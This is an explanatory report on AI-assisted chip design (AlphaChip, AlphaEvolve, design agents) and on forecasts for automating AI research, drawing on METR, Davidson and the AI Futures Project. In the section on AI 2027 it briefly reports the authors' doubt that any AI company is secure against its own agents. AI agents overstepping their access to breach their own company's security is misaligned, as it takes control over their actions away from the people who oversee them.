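5. The agent receives the negative of that cost as its reward, and training makes cheaper arrangements more likely.

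Cheng and colleagues followed advice from Google's engineers and used

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

AlphaChip's agent gets no reward until it has placed every macro. Ariane, a common test processor, has 133 macros, so the agent makes 133 decisions before getting any feedback. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing so many attempts, and proposes instead to learn from human experts' layouts what makes a layout good.

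Google addressed this problem by letting the agent practise on other blocks first. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that an agent without practice took 48 hours on Ariane to approach the results a practised agent could produce in six hours.

### Google's results and the dispute

Google published its chip-layout method, AlphaChip, in *Nature* in 2021. It reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google then used AlphaChip to lay out 10 blocks of the v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, which are all versions of its TPU AI chip. It also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor. AlphaChip laid out only parts of these chips, and people and other software did the rest of the design.

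In 2022, another group at Google argued that a well-implemented older method, simulated annealing, did better. Annealing starts with an arrangement and makes random changes, accepting harmful ones less often over time. An internal committee declined to publish the group's paper because it thought the data didn't support the conclusions. One of its authors, Igor Markov, later published a broader critique that also alleged bad research practices. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design tools. *Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum in September 2024, without correcting the results.

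Cheng and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaChip and reported disappointing results. Goldie and colleagues objected that this first test gave the agent no prior training, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience as the original work, stopped some training too early and relied on older chip technology. They compared the test to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go.

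These were serious objections, and Cheng and colleagues revised their study to address them. They used Google's pre-trained agent, trained for twice as long as recommended and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They also used about ten times as many experience collectors as before. This was still half as many as Google used, but Google's guidance suggested that adding more would save time without improving the layouts.

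Cheng and colleagues again found that annealing usually did better, with shorter wires in seven of nine designs and a better score on the placement objective in six. AlphaChip did better on timing, with a smaller total timing shortfall than annealing in six designs according to the paper's text, but only five according to its table. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

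The table shows their results for one of these, a four-core processor called BlackParrot in 7-nanometre technology. The timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive late, so smaller is better. The computing figures follow their convention of counting one graphics chip as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Wire length | Total timing shortfall | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | about 19,600 processor-hours |
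| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | about 780 processor-hours |
| Commercial tool | 6.1 m | 240 ns | about 5 processor-hours |
| Human expert | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours of work |

This is one of AlphaChip's worse results, but the difference in computation used is similar across the larger designs. Cheng and colleagues also found that the formula AlphaChip minimises was a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. Among 30 good layouts, the rank correlation between the formula's value and final quality was 0.40 for wire length and only 0.05 for the worst timing delay, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. An agent can therefore get better at minimising the formula without producing a better chip. Annealing has the same problem because it uses the same formula.

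The revised study makes it hard to believe that AlphaChip is generally better than the alternatives. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip failed on Google's chips, because nobody outside Google can repeat those tests. Goldie and colleagues say that in a blind internal study in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the comparison. The TPU team also chose AlphaChip's layouts for three generations of the TPU, an extremely valuable product, which is good evidence that the layouts were useful. It is weaker evidence that no other method could have produced equally good layouts, especially because commercial tools have improved since 2020.

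The dispute is bitter, but it matters fairly little for the pace of AI progress. According to the *Nature* paper, engineers spend months settling a chip's floor plan, partly because they have to revise it as the rest of the design changes. If AlphaChip removed all of that work, it might save a few months of a 33-month cycle. If Cheng and colleagues are right, existing software could already have saved much of that time.

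### AlphaEvolve's changes to circuits and code

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, is a more general system. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google has applied it to several layers of its computing infrastructure, from circuits to data centres.

AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog for a matrix multiplication circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Engineers checked that the circuit still gave the right answers and planned to include the change in a future TPU. This is a small contribution to chip design. DeepMind acknowledges that the synthesis software used later in the process had independently found the same saving.

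The changes to low-level code had larger and faster effects. AlphaEvolve made one of the matrix routines used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which produced the 1% cut in training time that Hindustan Times reported. Those figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, up to 32.5% faster. DeepMind says this kind of tuning used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

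Google recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing power by improving how its data centres schedule jobs. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes unused. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for matching jobs to machines so that this happens less often. Google could use the formula immediately on machines it already owned, whereas the new circuit could only be used in the next chip.

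All these tasks can be tested automatically, as can the software tasks on which AI has done best. Recovering stranded capacity can also provide only a small gain. If 5% of Google's computing power were stranded, for example, perfect scheduling would increase its usable capacity by only about 5%, and could do so only once.

### Agents, commercial tools and new companies

Newer systems try to automate whole stages of chip design. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) surveys several kinds of agents for electronic design automation. VerilogCoder plans a circuit, writes the Verilog and traces errors through the simulated signals. Sangam writes assertions, statements that must always be true of the circuit. Saarthi's developers present it as the first AI engineer for formal verification.

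Verification may be the most valuable stage for agents to take over, since it takes so much of engineers' time and a missed bug can delay a chip by months. It also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the results. But the agent needs a correct description of what the chip should do. If an engineer forgets to specify what happens when two requests arrive at once, the agent could prove that a faulty circuit meets its specification.

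Companies that sell chip design software have used machine learning for years. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020 to search for better settings for its layout tools, and said in early 2023 that customers had used it on 100 chips that went on to manufacturing. In February 2026, its competitor Cadence announced ChipStack, an agent that writes designs and tests, and fixes bugs. Cadence claims productivity gains of up to tenfold on these tasks, though most customers will probably see less. Even if ChipStack made all 12 months of logic design and verification in the earlier example ten times as fast, the 33-month cycle would only fall to about 22 months.

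Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate much more of the process. The company wants AI to design better chips and those chips to train better AI. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, which reflects investors' hopes more than how well the technology works. Better evidence would be a customer getting a competitive chip into production much faster than usual, but Ricursive has hardly had time to achieve that with any chip it started after its launch.

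### How much research Moore's law has needed

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend called Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that each doubling needed more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Despite this decline, the returns to research effort, r, were high because chips improved so much over the period. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, compared with 1.2 to 1.9 in Ho and Whitfill's main estimates for AI software.

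The comparison overstates what automated chip researchers could do. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Automated researchers can replace the people but still need the equipment. For instance, they would have to test a new way of printing transistors on real machines, and each test can take weeks. Transistor density is also an imperfect measure of a chip's value for AI, because that value depends heavily on how quickly data can reach the arithmetic units.

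To maintain Moore's law, chip research effort had to double only about once a decade. At that rate, it would take almost 70 years to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues expect that after full automation, better software alone could increase the number of automated researchers by the same factor over months or years.

If progress depended only on research effort, and 100 times the effort made it 100 times as fast, transistor density would double about once a week. Each design would be obsolete before a factory could make a single chip from it. The time and equipment needed for manufacturing are therefore likely to limit automated researchers long before a shortage of ideas does.

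### Three loops at three speeds

AI can increase its own computing resources by improving software, improving chip designs, and helping to build more factories. These three feedback loops differ in their speeds and physical limits.

Better software works on every suitable chip at once. A routine that runs 20% faster can be deployed across a whole data centre in a day. If AI improves the software it runs on, the main physical limit on this feedback loop is the stock of chips, particularly if researchers need more compute for experiments as models grow.

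Better chip designs can use existing factories, but they improve only the chips made after the change. Suppose factories can make as many chips in a year as the world already has, and a new design is twice as powerful. After a year of production, total computing power would have tripled instead of doubled. Cooling also limits designs, because packing more activity into a small area produces more heat to remove.

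**Building more factories** would allow the largest increase in chip production but take the longest. A 2021 study by John VerWey for Georgetown University found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The most advanced factories also need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. ASML could expand, but its specialised suppliers would have to expand too.

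Electricity limits these loops differently. If each chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt data centre can run 500,000 chips. Doubling the number of chips would require another gigawatt, plus new buildings, transformers and a grid connection. A design that did twice as much work per watt would double the centre's output with no extra power, and so would software that needed half as many calculations. Companies therefore have a reason to improve designs and software even if they can get as many chips as they want from factories.

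AI could eventually speed up the physical work too. Chan and colleagues mention that it could accelerate robotics and so help automate chip production. But the robots have to be manufactured, which is also slow. Concrete needs time to set, and new machines have to pass tests before a factory can rely on them. Construction could become several times faster and still be much slower than software development.

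### How linked loops can succeed where each would fail

Chips take much longer to improve than software, but they could still determine whether gains compound or fade. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, so a gain can spread through the network and eventually speed up research in the sector where it began. Growth is explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

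In a simplified version with only software and chips, research effort rises when software improves by one doubling. The extra effort can produce some further improvement before rising difficulty brings the pace back to where it was. Let R be the number of further doublings that one doubling leads to. R has four values, because software and chips each affect both themselves and each other.

The values below are illustrative, but they use figures from the research on each field:

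- **Software to software: 0.5.** If software's r is 1.5 and labour has one-third of the weight in AI research, an extra doubling of AI labour with the same chips pays for half a doubling.
- **Chips to software: 1.5.** Better chips increase both the AI workforce and the compute for experiments, so the full r applies.
- **Software to chips: 0.5.** Chip research has an r of 5, but AI labour has only 10% of the weight.
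- **Chips to chips: 0.5.** Better chips run more automated chip researchers, who again have only 10% of the weight.

On their own, both loops fade, because each doubling pays for only half of another. When each loop is below 1, as here, the pair still produces accelerating growth if

R(software to chips) × R(chips to software) > [1 − R(software to software)] × [1 − R(chips to chips)]

The left side, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, exceeds the right side, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the linked loops accelerate. The table shows the effects of a single doubling of software.

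| Round | Software alone | Software, with both loops | Chips, with both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 doubling | 1 doubling | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

In the first round, the software gain is as small as it would be without better chips. It recovers in the second round because the improved chips make more software research possible. Someone who measured only the software loop, over a period too short for new chips to arrive, would conclude that progress was going to fade.

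With these figures, AI labour needs 5% of the weight in chip research for the linked loops to cross the threshold. If the r for chips were 2.5 instead of 5, it would need 10%. Either share is small compared with what AI already does in software, although labour of any kind has less weight in chip research because so much of the spending goes on equipment.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek obtain a similar result from a fuller model. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The close match is partly a coincidence, because their 5% means something slightly different from the 5% above and their model includes money as a source of feedback. Both calculations suggest that a little automation outside software could have a large effect.

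The economic feedback works through investment. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the intuition that growth is explosive if every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. A company whose AI earns back more than the cost of its data centre can buy a larger one, even if the chips are no better. Without this kind of automation, adding machines eventually brings smaller and smaller gains because there aren't enough people to work with them. AI can do some of their work, so the gains shrink more slowly.

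The six-year figure is the least reliable part of the result because the table of rounds has no dates, and a round that needs new chips takes far longer than a software update. If the software feedback loop weakens without better hardware, each new burst of progress has to wait for new chips to be made. A fixed minimum time for making chips would then rule out a true singularity, by Ord's theorem.

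In the model, automation must also advance quickly enough to overcome hard-to-automate tasks, a requirement that is much harder to meet for chips than for software. Agents can take over most of a chip designer's work without any physical construction, but that would still leave nine months of the example's 33-month cycle. Shortening those nine months, and supplying enough factories and electricity to replace the world's chips every cycle, would require a kind of automation that has barely begun.

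## Dates derived from trends and models

Most forecasts of automated AI research concentrate on software and leave out factories and power supplies. The simplest extend METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches the length of a whole research project. More elaborate ones simulate the research and let AI speed it up. In both cases, the date depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

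An extrapolation needs a starting value, a doubling time and a target. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. METR found a doubling time of about seven months in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time was about three months among models from 2025 alone.

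A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates, counting from April 2026.

| Project length | Success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | 3.4 | February 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month | 80% | 5.8 | September 2027 | September 2029 |
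| One year | 50% | 7.0 | January 2028 | May 2030 |
| One year | 80% | 9.4 | August 2028 | October 2031 |

Requiring 80% success adds 2.4 doublings for either project length, which delays the date by seven months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one. This assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate. The gap between them doesn't seem to have widened, although some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had started to fall behind. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5, and the ratio for Mythos Preview is about 5.3.

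None of these dates marks one of the four thresholds. A system with a month-long horizon could finish half of the well-specified, month-long software tasks it received, but a company might still need people to decide which tasks were worth doing. AI can also speed up research long before it can manage long projects alone. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that a six-month horizon would probably be enough to double the pace of research at AI companies, and projected that horizon for early 2028 if the fast trend continued. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic reached about 2x in October 2026, when the horizons of public models were still far shorter than six months.

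The choice between three and seven months matters more than anything else in the table. Recent progress has been faster than the long-run trend. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend would put the 50% horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

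The faster rate may not last, though. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent growth to reinforcement learning, on which companies had previously spent little compute. A company can easily increase a small compute budget tenfold, but not one that already uses a large share of its chips. The essay therefore predicts that growth will return to the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027.

There is slight evidence that this has happened. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports an estimate by Todd that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success in November 2026, it matches a seven-month doubling time, which would give 32 hours from a starting value of 16, while a three-month doubling time would give about 80. This is a weak test, because Todd converted the figure from Anthropic's capability index and the starting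 value is only a lower limit.

Extrapolating from performance on real work gives later dates. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks was only about two hours in October 2026, which fits the 35% success rate OpenAI reports for tasks of four to eight hours. If that horizon keeps doubling every four months, agents would reach month-long projects in late 2028 and year-long ones in early 2030.

Another extrapolation directly estimates when AI's contribution will exceed half. Mowshowitz quotes Todd as extending Anthropic's own data to predict that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and two data points are too few to determine it. A straight line through 1% in March and 26% in August reaches 50% around January 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points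 reaches it in October 2026.

### How reliable the trend is

METR's tests have become too easy for the best models. Even the enlarged suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do. With so few failures, the data put only a weak upper limit on the estimated time horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. That uncertainty alone could move the dates in the table by 11 months at the faster rate and by more than two years at the slower one. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

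The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast by four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and affect the growth rate.

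A constant doubling time also implies that each doubling is about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

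Despite this, the timing of past gains favours forecasts of rapid progress. By Lee's figures, the best models took 21 months, from GPT-4 to o1, to get from 4 minutes to 40, and most of that stretch was easy. They then took only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours, which was harder. The recent acceleration is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the easy stretch. Fithian's result is a bigger problem for predicting future progress, because the extrapolation assumes that difficulty keeps rising steadily between 16 hours and 2,000, and nobody knows whether it does.

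Critics also object to the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. A computer scores every task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR accepts much of this on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do the scoring.

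METR's main defence is that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though from different levels. If so, unrealistic tasks make the dates too early by a fixed number of doublings. Naam also disputes this, arguing that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. At 80% success, Naam now estimates the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, and says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. At 50% success, OpenAI's figures since March suggest much faster growth. Neither comparison covers more than seven months, so another year of data from OpenAI would probably help resolve this more than any further reanalysis of the benchmark.

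In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, including some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI similarly tested six models on its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on its capability index.

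*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has a proper scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody can show that going from a time horizon of 1 hour to 2 is the same amount of improvement as going from 100 to 200. An exponential curve on one scale could be a straight line on another, so "AI is improving exponentially" is a doubtful claim about AI in general. A forecast, however, needs only a measure that grows predictably and has a known value at the threshold. Time horizons grow fairly predictably, but nobody knows how long a horizon full automation requires.

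### Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023

Before METR had published any horizons, forecasters used computing power to set the threshold. The best-known example is Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It works in a loop:

1. The largest training run determines what share of the world's cognitive tasks AI can do. The model measures the run in effective compute, with the algorithms of 2020 as the baseline.
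2. AI that can do more tasks adds labour to the economy, to chip research and to software research.
3. The extra labour produces more money, better chips and better algorithms, which make the next training run larger.

Davidson's central assumption was that training AI to do every task would take about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Training AI to do 20% of tasks would take about a ten-thousandth of that. Davidson's central estimates for when AI could do every task were around 2040, and the median time between 20% and 100% was about three years. Doing every task is a more demanding target than fully automating AI research, because it covers all cognitive work.

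The date depended most on the training requirement, which now looks too high, at least for AI research. If a leading training run in 2026 uses 10²⁷ operations and algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, effective compute is about 10³⁰ operations. That is a millionth of Davidson's requirement and a hundredth of what the model assumed for 20% automation. Yet AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. Nothing in the model implied that one industry's work would be automated so far ahead of everyone else's, although a company that sells AI to programmers has a strong incentive to start with programming.

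The date depends almost as much on how efficiency is measured. In the example, effective compute grows about tenfold a year if training compute grows 3.5-fold, so it would reach 10³⁶ in late 2032. If algorithms have instead become ten times as efficient every year, as the 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues mention suggests, effective compute is already 10³³ and would reach 10³⁶ in late 2028. Davidson's own expectations have evidently changed too. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which Davidson co-wrote, says that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation of AI research within a few years.

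### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded, has published the most influential dates. It forecasts several milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is the removal test applied only to coding, and people may still lead the research.
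- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** AI can take over AI research, which is close to full automation.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** AI is far better than people at such tasks.

The group's first scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It assumed that superhuman coders would make AI research five times as fast, superhuman researchers 25 times, and later systems hundreds or thousands of times. It estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up. For example, a step that would take people five years takes six months at ten times the speed. This is why, in the scenario, superintelligence follows so soon after automated coding. Long waits for training runs and chips would lengthen those last steps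 the most.

In December 2025, the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model. It uses effective compute to estimate the combined coding labour of people and AI. Coding labour, compute for experiments and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) determine how quickly software improves, and better software raises effective compute again.

At first, the group used time horizons to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. It later gave most weight to another measure, partly because it wasn't clear that any finite horizon would be long enough. The new measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Brendan explained the change in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) with a simple version of the calculation. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so that

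months until AC = d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where U_now is the uplift today, U_AC is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. On these estimates, an Automated Coder would arrive after 21 months, in spring 2028. In the table, only one of these numbers changes at a time.

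| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | 33 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months | 15 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | 42 |

The date depends most on the doubling time and hardly at all on the threshold, the most speculative of the three numbers. The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers implied that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff exaggerate their gains more as models improve, the estimated doubling time is too short.

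The group also extrapolates revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo found it striking that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because one person chose all the inputs and the three estimates share a model of compute growth. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may still have been biased.

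They also disagree about how far to trust the model. For Brendan, the model produced a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for factors the model leaves out. Lifland moved the forecast later for similar reasons, including a possible shortage of training data.

### Four years later, then four years earlier

The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions since *AI 2027*.

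| When published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes human level | Mid-2027 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 (model), late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 (model) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
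| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The dates for 2025 come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and Isshiki's Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). The rows aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ. *AI 2027* was one scenario, not an average of its authors' views. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder at the time was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028.

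The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the move in April 2026 partly to METR's revised time horizons. The November revision was much larger. Lifland had expected a Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 and now expects one in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Benchmark trends had also accelerated in a way that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance.

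Such a large change depends heavily on one redacted report, which a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said "is missing too much". If the speed-up factor is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, instead of 1.9, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a third as large as the central estimate implies. At a doubling time of five months, that contribution would triple in about eight months, so an error of this size would move a date in late 2027 to 2028. Moving it back to 2030 would require a much longer doubling time or a bottleneck that the model leaves out.

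### What *AI 2027* got right about 2026

The dates for some of the scenario's predictions have now passed. According to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, its faster curve put the 80% time horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August, and Mythos Preview was still at three hours in April 2026. The scenario also predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench by late summer 2025, when the best score was about 75%. AI was improving quickly on both measures but had fallen behind the scenario within months of its publication.

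In mid-2026, the group concluded that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

The authors think their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They did worse on politics. In the scenario, China has merged its AI projects and made compute a national priority by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of either. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. They had also expected leading companies to be secure against criminal hackers and insiders, but they doubt that any company is secure against its own agents.

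Naam's comparison is much less favourable. On the scenario's chart, AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, more than 100 times the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. The chart used METR's scale, and Naam acknowledges that the scenario's authors had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. The chart was therefore a much better forecast of benchmark results than of how useful AI would be to a researcher.

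By November, the group believed that AI's effect on research speed was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A few months earlier, it had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Anthropic's newest models may explain some of the change, but a new way of measuring the effect probably explains much of it. The scenario's most important number hasn't yet had a real test, since one assessment was the main reason it went from well behind schedule to well ahead within months.

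### Models with later dates

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a date about five years later than the AI Futures Project's newest forecast. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, since 99% automation is just short of full automation but far beyond automated coding. The model also predates Mythos Preview and METR's work at Anthropic. When it was published, the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder was 2031, only a year before METR's date.

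The remaining difference is in the method. METR's model has 8 adjustable numbers and the AI Futures Model has 33. METR objected in particular to one that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less time than the one before. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

For example, suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about 16,000 hours, or eight working years. That is ten doublings from Mythos Preview's, and the first doubling takes four months.

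| Each doubling compared with the last | Months for ten doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 26 | June 2028 |
| The same | 40 | August 2029 |
| 10% longer | 64 | August 2031 |

METR's time horizon data are too noisy to show reliably whether the doubling time changes by 10% with each doubling. METR says that a plain exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects a curve that levels off because horizons haven't shown any sign of slowing. That is reasonable as a description of the past, but the data can't rule out a slowdown that starts next year. The AI Futures Project's switch to coding uplift largely answers METR's objection, since uplift needs only a few doublings to reach the threshold, so small changes in their length add up less.

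The 2025 model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives later dates for a different reason. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If compute grows half as fast, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months, and AI would reach 80% success on month-long projects in early 2033 instead of September 2029. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they found that this could happen seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. *METR Time Horizons* argues that compute can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030, because that would cost trillions of dollars.

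The strict link between compute and horizons already looks doubtful. Compute grew three- to fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while horizons grew about tenfold. Reinforcement learning may have given companies a one-time gain, in which case the old relationship could return. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI researchers can keep improving software after growth in compute slows. If the returns to research effort are well above 1 with a fixed stock of chips, the 2033 date is too late. If those returns are below 1, the later dates become much more likely unless AI reaches the threshold while companies can still afford to keep multiplying their compute.

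## Dates given by researchers, companies and critics

A forecasting model can include only what its makers can quantify. People who train AI systems also know how often promising ideas fail, and can allow for that when they give a date. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century, partly because not everyone is answering the same question.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) give the most detailed recent account of what AI researchers expect. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were at universities, and five were at other businesses or nonprofits. The paper describes the interviewees as leading researchers, although five were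 PhD students.

The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, how the risks compared with other risks from AI, and what evidence would change the interviewee's mind. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Field and colleagues don't report how many expected an explosion. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 people must therefore have held both this doubt and the view that the risk is among the most severe. The two are consistent, because even a small chance of something very dangerous can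 be a serious risk.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while university researchers more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company staff said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that AI companies have to impress investors, and that believers tend to leave universities for those companies. One PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If all of this is true, neither group's opinion is strong evidence without the reasons behind it.

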